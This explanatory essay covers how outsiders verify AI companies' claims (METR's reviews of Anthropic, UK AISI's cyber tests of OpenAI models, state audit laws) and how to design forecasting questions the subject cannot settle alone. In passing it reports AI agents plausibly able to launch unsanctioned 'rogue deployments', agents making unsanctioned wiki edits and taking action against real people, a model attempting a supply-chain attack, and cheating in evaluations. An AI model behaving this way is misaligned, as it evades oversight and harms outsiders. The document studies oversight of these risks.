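Anyone can look up the price of Bitcoin, but only OpenAI has the records of how its agents behave inside the company, and only Anthropic knows how much of its research is done by AI. To verify what these companies say, outsiders need to examine their internal evidence. In 2026 outside evaluators got closer to that evidence than before, and Illinois passed the first US law requiring audits of AI developers. How much a reader can learn from these checks depends on the terms under which the evaluators and auditors work.

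### Five tests of independence

A company that appoints its own checker can pick a lenient one, and can replace a strict one the following year. OpenAI and Microsoft, for instance, announced an expert panel to verify artificial general intelligence without saying who would choose its members.

Auditors in Gujarat became far more accurate under reforms that included paying them from a central fund instead of having the factories pay them. Free computing, future contracts and the hope of a job can also make auditors dependent on an AI developer, just as a fee can.

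A checker who reads only the company's report can find gaps in its argument but can't tell whether the company left something out.

*May the checker publish without the company's consent?* If not, the public may see only the favourable reviews.

*What follows a bad finding?* A regulator might fine the company or block a release, or nothing might happen beyond some embarrassment.

No current check of an AI developer clearly counts as independent verification in the strict sense, but some come much closer than others.

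### Evaluators whom the company invites

METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The terms of these assessments changed considerably during 2026.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four developers, February to March | Their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information | Could redact non-public information or drop out silently, but could not veto the report |
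| Review of Anthropic's claims about misaligned models, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Could redact or veto |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

The pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents couldn't have made these deployments very hard to shut down.

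METR disclosed that any company could leave the pilot, without METR telling anyone, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then left, readers would have seen the same four names. METR also said that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though a customer or regulator might have wanted them.

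Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An outsider can review that argument much faster than they could build an independent case. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

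Reviews on such terms can still be critical. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. The section relied partly on a staff survey, a method that METR had found hard to calibrate. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the section also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR wrote the updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. So an unfavorable finding had some effect, although nothing obliged the company to respond.

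#### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's closest look at a developer ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units AI companies use to measure use of their models), mostly for data analysis.

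In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic also gave them company hardware and desks, and that it had no veto over their risk analysis.

This access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report, which no outsider could have found. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator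 implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But if a forecasting platform had asked whether Anthropic would report a speed-up of at least two by August, the question would have settled "no" on a gap of 0.03, far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Readers would not have known how close it was.

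METR also published an unwelcome conclusion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but could not show most of its reasons for them. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

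In November Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons' business and science committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused to supply the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

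Anthropic has a real reason for secrecy, since a method that doubles the speed of research would be valuable to its competitors. But a second evaluator could check METR's work without full publication by examining the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms, much as engineering colleges repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to represent the company's public mission, could appoint that evaluator in place of the company's managers. The Trust is allowed to request an external review of the risk report, but it had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

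### A government tests OpenAI's models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within a government department, so no AI company employs its staff or sets its budget. But it is not a regulator, and companies work with it voluntarily.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cybersecurity test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike many such tests, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

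OpenAI let AISI test versions of the models that ordinary customers can't get, with the cybersecurity safeguards switched off. With the safeguards on, refusals might have hidden what the models could do. The results therefore measure the models' underlying ability, not how much help a customer could get from the public version.

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" cybersecurity rating of both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy bears mainly on the second criterion. It was one simulated network with nobody defending it, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

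GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). If the true success rate were 78%, twelve successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20, so the model can't be much less reliable than that on this network. Repeating the test a hundred times would narrow the range further, but wouldn't measure the model's reliability on other networks.

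This claim was also easier to check than most, because OpenAI had already given its models the most alarming rating. An outside test matters more when a company says its model is below a dangerous threshold, because that rating lets it release the model with fewer precautions. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future, and the same network could then expose a rating that is too low.

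### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, adds an audit requirement. DLA Piper (2026) sees the three laws as an emerging national standard for disclosure in practice, although Congress has passed nothing similar.

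| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

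These laws discourage silence and false statements, but they still rely heavily on the company's own account. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as generally tracking the other two, each developer sets its own danger thresholds, tests its own models and publishes a summary of the results. The developer may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

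The definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. If thieves copied the weights of a company's most dangerous model, the theft would not count unless it caused a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Deception by a model counts only if the model was undermining the developer's controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The two months of edits that OpenAI's agents made to a German wiki might well fall outside that definition, and OpenAI would be the first to decide whether they did. The 72 hours begin only when the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

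The public won't see the incident reports, because Illinois exempts them from its freedom of information law. From 2029 the state will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. A forecaster who predicted that a particular company would have an incident in 2028 might never learn whether it did.

#### Employees as a check on the company

A whistleblower can reveal what a company left out of its report. In Illinois, the Act protects employees who tell state or federal officials, or certain people inside the company, about a violation or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to those who use it. Officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report, see these reports at least once a quarter.

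But this Act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and notices something alarming in the logs may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The Act also doesn't protect people who go to journalists, like the OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki.

An employee who suffers retaliation also needs a way to enforce the law. In California, covered employees can sue the company themselves and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

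### Compulsory audits in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A developer is large if it has trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and if it and its affiliates had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year.

The company must give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises, and it may forbid them to take notes or copies.

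The Act is weaker on appointment and payment, because the company chooses and pays its auditor. The company can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the Act doesn't define. But the company could still replace the auditor after a critical audit, which could put pressure on an auditor with few other clients.

The company also partly controls what is published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, it must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why. The state's attorney general also receives the redacted copy. The Act exempts any full copy that officials hold from public records requests, so they may sometimes obtain one, but it gives them no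 automatic right to it.

The audit covers only one section of the Act, which deals with frameworks, published risk assessments and false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor will therefore examine how a company identifies and responds to incidents, but need not check that it reported every one to the state. The auditor also judges the company against its own framework, so a company with lenient thresholds could pass more easily than one with strict thresholds.

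If an audit goes badly, the attorney general can sue for a fine. Even the maximum fine of $3 million would not deter the manufacturer whose false report was worth $10 million, if it could keep the gain. Deterrence would have to come mostly from bad publicity, and a heavily redacted report may not attract much.

| | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | UK test of OpenAI's models | Illinois audit, from 2028 |
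|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the checker? | Anthropic invited METR | The UK government, with OpenAI's cooperation | The developer |
| Who pays? | METR, apart from free tokens | The UK government | The developer |
| What does the checker see? | Internal data and staff | Models with safeguards off | Everything reasonably necessary |
| Who controls publication? | METR, but Anthropic may redact | AISI published its own report | The developer, which must publish but may redact |
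| What follows a bad finding? | Nothing fixed | Nothing fixed | A possible fine |

### Proposals for stronger checks

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". AI auditors have only begun to develop such standards, a process that has taken financial auditors generations. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

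The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former policy adviser Miles Brundage, made a broader proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which defined four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Such labels would help readers distinguish a week of reading documents from a year inside the company, both of which might otherwise be described as "independently audited". But the labels describe how thorough the audit was, and a company that chooses its auditor may still choose one reluctant to give bad news.

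The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would take the choice away from AI companies by placing government evaluators inside them. As of 4 December 2026 it had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft would also let the government block dangerous models, so a bad finding could have far more serious consequences than an Illinois fine.

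Having governments appoint the evaluators would remove one conflict of interest but might create others. A government may buy AI for its own agencies, or want its country's companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. Evaluators who spend years in the same building as the people they supervise may come to share their outlook, and some will hope to be hired by the company. Governments could reduce these risks by moving evaluators between companies and restricting the jobs they can take afterwards.

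Developers, rather than taxpayers, could fund the audits. From 2027, Illinois will charge large developers a share of the state's cost of administering the Act. A similar levy could pay for auditors whom the state assigns, so no single company would control the appointment.

### Objections and replies

Opening a company's records to auditors creates a risk of leaks, which METR tries to reduce by limiting who knows what. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But strict secrecy can weaken an audit, because an auditor who is not allowed to take notes will find it harder to defend a critical finding later.

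Testing can also cause harm. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). Such incidents are a good reason to secure test systems, and AISI has since changed its own, but they are a weaker reason to leave testing to the companies, because models had also broken into outside systems during tests that companies ran.

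Cost seems a minor objection for the largest developers. METR's stay at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's work. At an assumed $10,000 a week, that would come to $270,000, or about five hours of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold. This estimate excludes the time the company's own staff spend answering questions, and a full compliance audit would cover many more topics. Small developers would find that harder to afford, but the Illinois duty doesn't apply to them.

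Finding the people may be harder. Ten assessments the size of METR's would keep about six people busy for a year, but they would need to understand how companies train the latest models, and those companies are trying to hire people with the same knowledge. If only two or three organisations can do the work, that limits a company's ability to shop for a lenient auditor, but regulators also can't easily replace an auditor that has grown too close to its clients.

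METR's account of its pilot is the best evidence that evaluators can become dependent on the companies they examine even when the companies don't pay them. METR needs access, and each company can refuse it. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would remove that threat. In the meantime, evaluators can at least disclose the terms of their access, as METR did, so that readers know which unflattering claims might be missing.

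False reassurance is a more serious problem because it can happen even when the checker does everything right. A reader who hears that METR reviewed a risk report may not learn that METR saw only the report. Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing AI agents could use changed the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. It also found cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations, which could make a model look stronger than it is unless testers notice. Evaluators can respond by stating exactly what they tested, under which conditions, and what they did not see, but people may not read those details.

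Checks also go out of date quickly. METR's May review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI had already tested in April. Anthropic's August risk report described the situation as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the automated research section nearly four months after that date, on 5 November. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold between annual audits.

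One approach is to examine the company instead of a single model. METR designed its pilot this way, to be repeated periodically regardless of model releases. A finding that managers can overrule the safety team, or that nobody reads a monitoring system's alerts, may stay true through several generations of models. Evaluators working inside the company could also see a new model before its release. Both approaches still require testing each new model's abilities, because a sound process doesn't guarantee that the next model will be safe.

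### What an outsider can check today

Some claims about AI companies don't need an auditor at all.

| Claim | What a check requires |
|---|---|
| The company has published a safety framework, or changed it | Saved copies of the document |
| A released model can do a certain task | A customer account and a good test |
| A model is harmless even without its safeguards | A special version from the company |
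| Training used a certain amount of computing | The company's training records |
| The company had no serious incidents last year | Internal logs, and staff who can speak freely |
| AI does a certain share of the company's research | Usage data and interviews |

Kinniment and colleagues tested publicly available models for their November results, so another group could repeat the work without permission from the developers. But a company's most capable model may be unreleased. A forecast about "the best AI model" may therefore be settled by evidence from public models that are months behind the ones the company's staff are using.

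Incidents that stay inside a company are harder to count. METR maintains a collection that includes cases from public reports, cheating in its own tests, and incidents companies reported to it privately, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The private reports give METR a fuller picture than any journalist has, though they include only what the companies chose to share.

Outsiders can partly see how fast AI research is moving, and can debate the trends, using published benchmark scores. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, and estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

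The cause of an acceleration is harder to work out. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If progress is twice as fast as before, that would mean it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. To separate the effect of AI from the effects of more staff and more computing power, METR needed internal figures for all three, and it still called the result substantially uncertain.

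Outsiders can estimate training compute from the number of chips a company has and how long it probably used them, but the error may be large. This uncertainty matters for the law as well as for forecasts. If a developer says its largest training run used $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, it falls just below the Illinois threshold and the state requires no audit. No auditor would then check whether the true figure was $1.1 \times 10^{26}$, which is above the threshold.

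## Writing questions that the subject cannot settle alone

A question writer can decide in advance what counts as evidence, which determines how much the answer depends on the company's own word. This choice matters because the writer can't make a company open its records, and few forecasts will ever get an audit. Every way of reducing the company's control has a drawback, usually extra work or a question that matches less closely what people wanted to know.

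### Choosing what to measure

The simplest protection is to use a measure that the subject doesn't produce. A question about the manufacturer's accidents could use hospital admissions from its plants instead of the company's log. But admissions don't include cuts that a company nurse bandages, and the company could lower the count by treating more injuries on site.

Manifold's *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* has the same weakness. It resolves based on scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, using the website AI Digest as its source. An AI company can't make it resolve "yes" just by claiming success. But a system could beat the best human score on RE-Bench and still be poor at deciding which research is worth doing. Traders put the chance of a "yes" before 2027 at 84%, and anyone who read only the title would take that as a forecast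 about research in general.

An honest measure of something merely related to the question can be a worse guide than a biased report that answers it directly. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a company's AI can do a researcher's job, and that every capable system passes a benchmark, along with half of the incapable ones. The benchmark will then show a pass 70% of the time, and only 57% of passes will come from a capable system. In the earlier example of a company that reported success after 30% of its failures and hid 10% of its successes, a "yes" was right 67% of the time. However, outsiders can study how well the benchmark tracks real work, while the company's error rates are hidden and may get worse as the stakes rise.

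A writer can also require two sources to agree. Suppose an outside tester reports 10% of failures as successes and misses 20% of successes, and that the tester's errors are unrelated to the company's. Requiring a "yes" from both cuts the chance of a false "yes" after a failure from 30% to 3%, but raises the chance of missing a real success from 10% to 28%. If the second source only repeats the company's press release, the chance of a false "yes" stays at 30%.

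One of Kalshi's golf contracts ranks the sources that can settle it, with the tournament's governing body first, followed by ESPN, Fox Sports and others. A ranked list helps if the governing body publishes nothing, but not if it publishes something false, because the judge then never gets to the second source.

### Fixing the definitions

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for less than 100 dollars. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant", and the dispute went to an arbiter. To catch such problems early, Metaculus recommends a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who sees the future perfectly could say whether the event happened. If a question fails, Metaculus suggests splitting it into several narrower ones.

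Careful definitions keep a company from stretching a term, but the company may still be the only accepted source of evidence. Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* has unusually detailed rules. The AI agent must be able to change a training run's settings without human review and resume after a failure without permission. But the question can settle "yes" only if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind officially states that this happened. If a leaked log proved that an agent had managed such a run, the question would still settle "no" without that statement. The rules are also inconsistent with the title, which refers to a run costing more than $1 million, while the criteria require more than $10 million.

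Fixed definitions also become outdated. A writer in 2026 has to guess which tasks will separate a real AI researcher from a good assistant in 2028. If the guess is poor, the judge must either apply a definition that no longer makes sense or change it after people have made their forecasts.

### Deadlines, silence and annulment

A question needs a deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. The dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale arose because the contract didn't clearly separate the two. A question might cover events up to 31 March and accept evidence until 30 September. Tying up money for those six months costs traders about 1.8 cents in interest on a 90-cent share, at 4% a year. On a platform without money, forecasters just wait longer to learn how they did.

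The rules should also specify how a question settles if no evidence arrives. If the company wants a "yes", the question should settle "no" by default, so that the company gains nothing by hiding a failure. This approach doesn't work when the company wants a "no", as with "Will the company have a serious incident?", because it would be absurd to settle that question "yes" just because the company published nothing. The writer can instead ask whether an outside reviewer with access to the records will certify that there was no serious incident. Silence then counts against the company, although forecasters have to predict whether a review will take place as well as what it will find.

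Annulling a question cancels forecasters' scores on it. That is fairer to them than an arbitrary answer, but it may let the subject erase a result it dislikes. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* depends on results from a test that OpenAI runs, and it resolves as ambiguous if nobody publishes any for 2026. Suppose OpenAI would publish a score only if it exceeded 30%. The question could then never resolve to an answer below 30%, even if a low score was likely, so a sensible forecaster would give those answers no probability.

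Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Neither outcome is scored. Metaculus also warns against questions that have no clear way to resolve as "no". "Has the company secretly trained a more powerful model?" is an example, because a leak could prove that it has but almost nothing could prove that it hasn't. If the platform annuls the question whenever there is no leak, it can only ever record a "yes".

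### Naming a panel

A panel of judges can weigh evidence that a question's rules don't cover. In Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, three judges are to review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026 and count those in which an AI agent did the whole project with fewer than ten short human instructions. The question resolves "yes" if they count ten such papers. The question's author has a separate $1,000 bet on "no", so it makes sense to leave the decision to others.

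However, the author had named only one of the three judges and didn't explain how to choose the top 20 papers. A panel would also change who interprets the evidence without adding to it, because the judges can't watch the research being done. They would have to rely on what the researchers tell them, and researchers may want to play up the AI's role or their own.

Metaculus uses panels, called Resolution Councils, for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the platform. This limit is understandable, since good judges are scarce and need time.

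### How three platforms treat missing or doubtful sources

The platforms' general rules apply when a question's own rules run out. The table describes the rules they had published by 2025.

| | Metaculus | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The named source disappears | Administrators look for an equivalent, unless the question forbids it | Judges may use an archived copy or an equivalent | Kalshi may name a new source and change the contract's terms |
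| Nobody can tell what happened | "Ambiguous", with no scores | The contract's own rules apply, and disputes go to a token vote | Kalshi pays out at the last traded price, or a committee divides the money |
| The subject's own statement | Can count, and the question should say whether it tracks the statement or the truth | Can count if the contract allows it | Can count, as Tesla's delivery figures do |

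None of these rules requires the source to be independent of the subject, but the platforms differ in what they can do about a source that looks dishonest. Suppose reporters show, before settlement, that a carmaker has inflated its delivery figures. Metaculus administrators may replace a source they judge "inadequate", unless the question is explicitly about what that source publishes. Kalshi may replace a source if something has materially affected its reliability. If a Polymarket contract names one source and doesn't mention news reports, the contract settles on that source's figures, whatever the reporters have found.

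Polymarket's approach is more predictable, because traders know which number to watch. Under the other two approaches, the market's resolution is more likely to match what happened, but traders have to guess whether the platform will step in.

Kalshi's last-price rule has the drawback of not rewarding people who knew better than the market, because the price records what traders believed before the evidence ran out. If a contract last traded at 10 cents, each "yes" share pays 10 cents and each "no" share pays 90. Kalshi used a similar rule in February 2026, when Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was killed while a contract on whether he would leave office was open. Under a clause covering death, the exchange paid out at the last price before he died. Traders who had expected a full "yes" payout were furious, and Kalshi refunded fees and net losses, according to Breen's *Kalshi Codifies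 Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

### A worked example: OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The descriptions of that goal have varied.

| Date | Description of the March 2028 goal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A fully autonomous researcher that can run independent projects | The Decoder |
| June 2026 | AI doing "a significant fraction of our research", alongside OpenAI's staff | Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit* |
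| September 2026 | An AI researcher that can work "under human supervision" | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | A system that could set its own research questions | Fortune (2026) |

Suppose that by March 2028 AI does 40% of OpenAI's research, but people still choose every question and check every result. That would probably meet the June description but not the October 2025 one, so OpenAI could announce success without saying anything false.

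A weak question would be: "Will OpenAI have an automated AI researcher by 31 March 2028? This settles 'yes' if OpenAI announces that it has one, and 'no' otherwise." Real contracts take this form. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, for example, pays out if OpenAI announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence, and its rules include the line "Outcome verified from OpenAI." In both cases OpenAI supplies the definition, the evidence and the date.

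A stronger version might look like this:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Title | Will outside testers confirm that OpenAI had an automated AI researcher by 31 March 2028? |
| Task | The system attempts 20 AI research projects, each about four weeks' work for an experienced researcher. Ten come with a specific question. The other ten give only a broad topic, and the system must choose the question. |
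| Human help | No more than five short messages per project |
| Pass mark | Judges who don't know which reports came from AI rate at least 12 of the 20 as good as a human researcher's report on the same question or topic |
| Testers | An organisation that OpenAI does not choose, pay or direct, which the platform names before forecasting opens |
| System | A copy that OpenAI froze on or before 31 March 2028 |
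| Evidence deadline | The testers publish their results by 30 September 2028 |
| Refused access | If OpenAI has not given access by 31 May, the testers use the best OpenAI model that was publicly available on 31 March. A pass settles "yes". A fail settles "no", with the note "access refused". |
| Annulment | Only if the testers can't finish for reasons unrelated to OpenAI |

The frozen copy matters because testing whatever OpenAI had in September would credit the company with abilities its AI didn't have in March. At the pace METR measured in 2026, AI time horizons would roughly triple in the six months between the event date and the evidence deadline.

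The rule on refused access prevents OpenAI from cancelling a question it expects to fail, but it makes the forecast harder to interpret. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the private system could pass, an independent 50% chance that OpenAI will allow the test, and no chance that a public model will pass. The right forecast is 30%, which a reader could easily mistake for doubt about the technology. OpenAI might also prefer a "no", perhaps to avoid regulation, and refusing access would produce one. The "access refused" note at least lets researchers analyse those cases separately.

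#### What the stronger version still misses

With only 20 projects, luck could easily change the result. A system that succeeds half the time would still reach the pass mark of 12 about 25% of the time, and one that succeeds 70% of the time would fall short about 11% of the time. More projects would help, but the human reports alone for 20 would already take 80 weeks of work, or $800,000 at an assumed $10,000 a week. Metaculus normally allows only about 15 minutes, so somebody else would have to pay.

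The projects also differ from the work OpenAI wants to automate. OpenAI's researchers use private code and run experiments on far more computing power than an outside tester could afford. A system might do well on small, tidy projects and badly inside OpenAI, or the reverse. The test also can't measure what fraction of the company's research AI does, which is how Altman and Pachocki described the goal in June.

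The testers also can't be sure which version of the model they have received. OpenAI could supply one tuned for this kind of test, or a weakened one if it wanted the question to resolve "no". Checking this would require a kind of access to internal records that evaluators have only begun to get.

### Asking whether it will happen and whether the company will say so

The weak question, about what the subject announces, is still worth asking if its title makes that clear, because customers, investors and regulators will react to an announcement whether or not it is true. If the title is unclear, readers may mistake a forecast of the announcement for a forecast of the event. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* resolves based on what OpenAI reports. It is based on a Metaculus question about when OpenAI *reports* reaching certain risk levels, but the Manifold title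 leaves out the reporting.

A platform could ask two questions side by side: "Will outside testers confirm that OpenAI had an automated AI researcher by 31 March 2028?" and "Will OpenAI announce by 30 September 2028 that it had one by that date?" Suppose forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 35% and the chance of an announcement at 70%. Those forecasts imply at least a 35% chance that OpenAI will make an announcement that the testers don't confirm.

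The gap between the two forecasts gives only the minimum probability of an announcement without confirmation. If both forecasts were 50%, the gap would be zero, but the announcement and the confirmation might still never occur together. A third question is therefore needed: "If OpenAI announces it, will the testers confirm it?" Metaculus offers such conditional questions and annuls them if the condition isn't met. An answer of 45%, combined with the first two forecasts, would be enough to calculate the probability of each combination of announcement and confirmation.

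| | Testers confirm | Testers don't confirm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces success | 31.5% | 38.5% | 70% |
| OpenAI does not | 3.5% | 26.5% | 30% |
| Total | 35% | 65% | 100% |

The forecasters in this example think an unconfirmed announcement is the most likely outcome. They also think OpenAI is very unlikely to both have a researcher that passes and keep quiet about it. A single forecast of 70% would not have shown either belief.

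A wide gap may mean that people expect OpenAI to lie, to use a looser definition than the testers', or to refuse them access. The question writer can narrow these possibilities by counting only an announcement that the system meets the published task definition, and by asking separately whether OpenAI will admit the testers. Changes in the gap over time are also useful. If a confident interview with an executive raises the announcement forecast and leaves the other unchanged, forecasters have learned about the company's publicity plans but little about its technology.

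Running an expensive test for every such pair would be impractical. A platform could instead test a random fifth of the claims, chosen only after forecasting closes, and multiply the scores on those questions by five. Each forecaster's expected score would be the same as if the platform had tested every claim, though chance would affect the actual scores more. The method still depends on companies admitting the testers when their claims are selected.

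### Paying forecasters when nobody can check

Some questions will never be tested against outside evidence. In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction*, which pays people according to how their reports relate to those of others, so nobody has to learn the true answer.

Suppose two testers each try out an AI system and privately report whether it is capable of a certain job. They and the organiser agree beforehand that there is a 50% chance that it is, and that each tester has an 80% chance of reaching the right verdict. A tester who concludes "capable" should expect the other to agree with probability

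$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68.$$

A tester who concludes "not capable" should put the chance that the other tester reports "capable" at only 32%. The organiser turns each report into a forecast that the other tester will report "capable", using 68% for a report of "capable" and 32% for "not capable", and scores it against what the other tester reports. The organiser pays each tester 100 dollars multiplied by one minus the Brier score.

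| What a tester does | Expected pay |
|---|---|
| Concludes "capable" and says so, while the other is honest | 78 dollars |
| Concludes "capable" but says "not capable", while the other is honest | 65 dollars |
| Always says "capable", as the other also does | 90 dollars |

If the other tester is honest, honesty pays better than lying. But this relies on a *common prior*: everyone must start with the same beliefs about how likely the system is to be capable and how reliable the testers are. Suppose one tester starts out 90% sure that the system is capable, then concludes from the test that it isn't. That tester would still see about a 62% chance that the other will report "capable", so reporting "capable" would earn about $76 on average, and the honest report about $68.

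The last row of the table shows a more basic problem. Two testers who agree always to say "capable" earn more than two honest ones, without testing anything. They would earn just as much by always saying "not capable". In a 2014 online experiment, *Trick or Treat*, Gao and colleagues found that participants tended to settle on uninformative answers under peer prediction, while most were honest without it.

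Later peer prediction designs make collusion less profitable by comparing answers across many similar tasks, so that two people who give the same answer for every task earn little. That could work for hundreds of factory inspections, but OpenAI will reach its March 2028 deadline only once. Peer prediction can also fail without collusion. If OpenAI shows both testers the same polished demonstration, they may honestly agree and both be wrong.

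#### Markets that settle themselves

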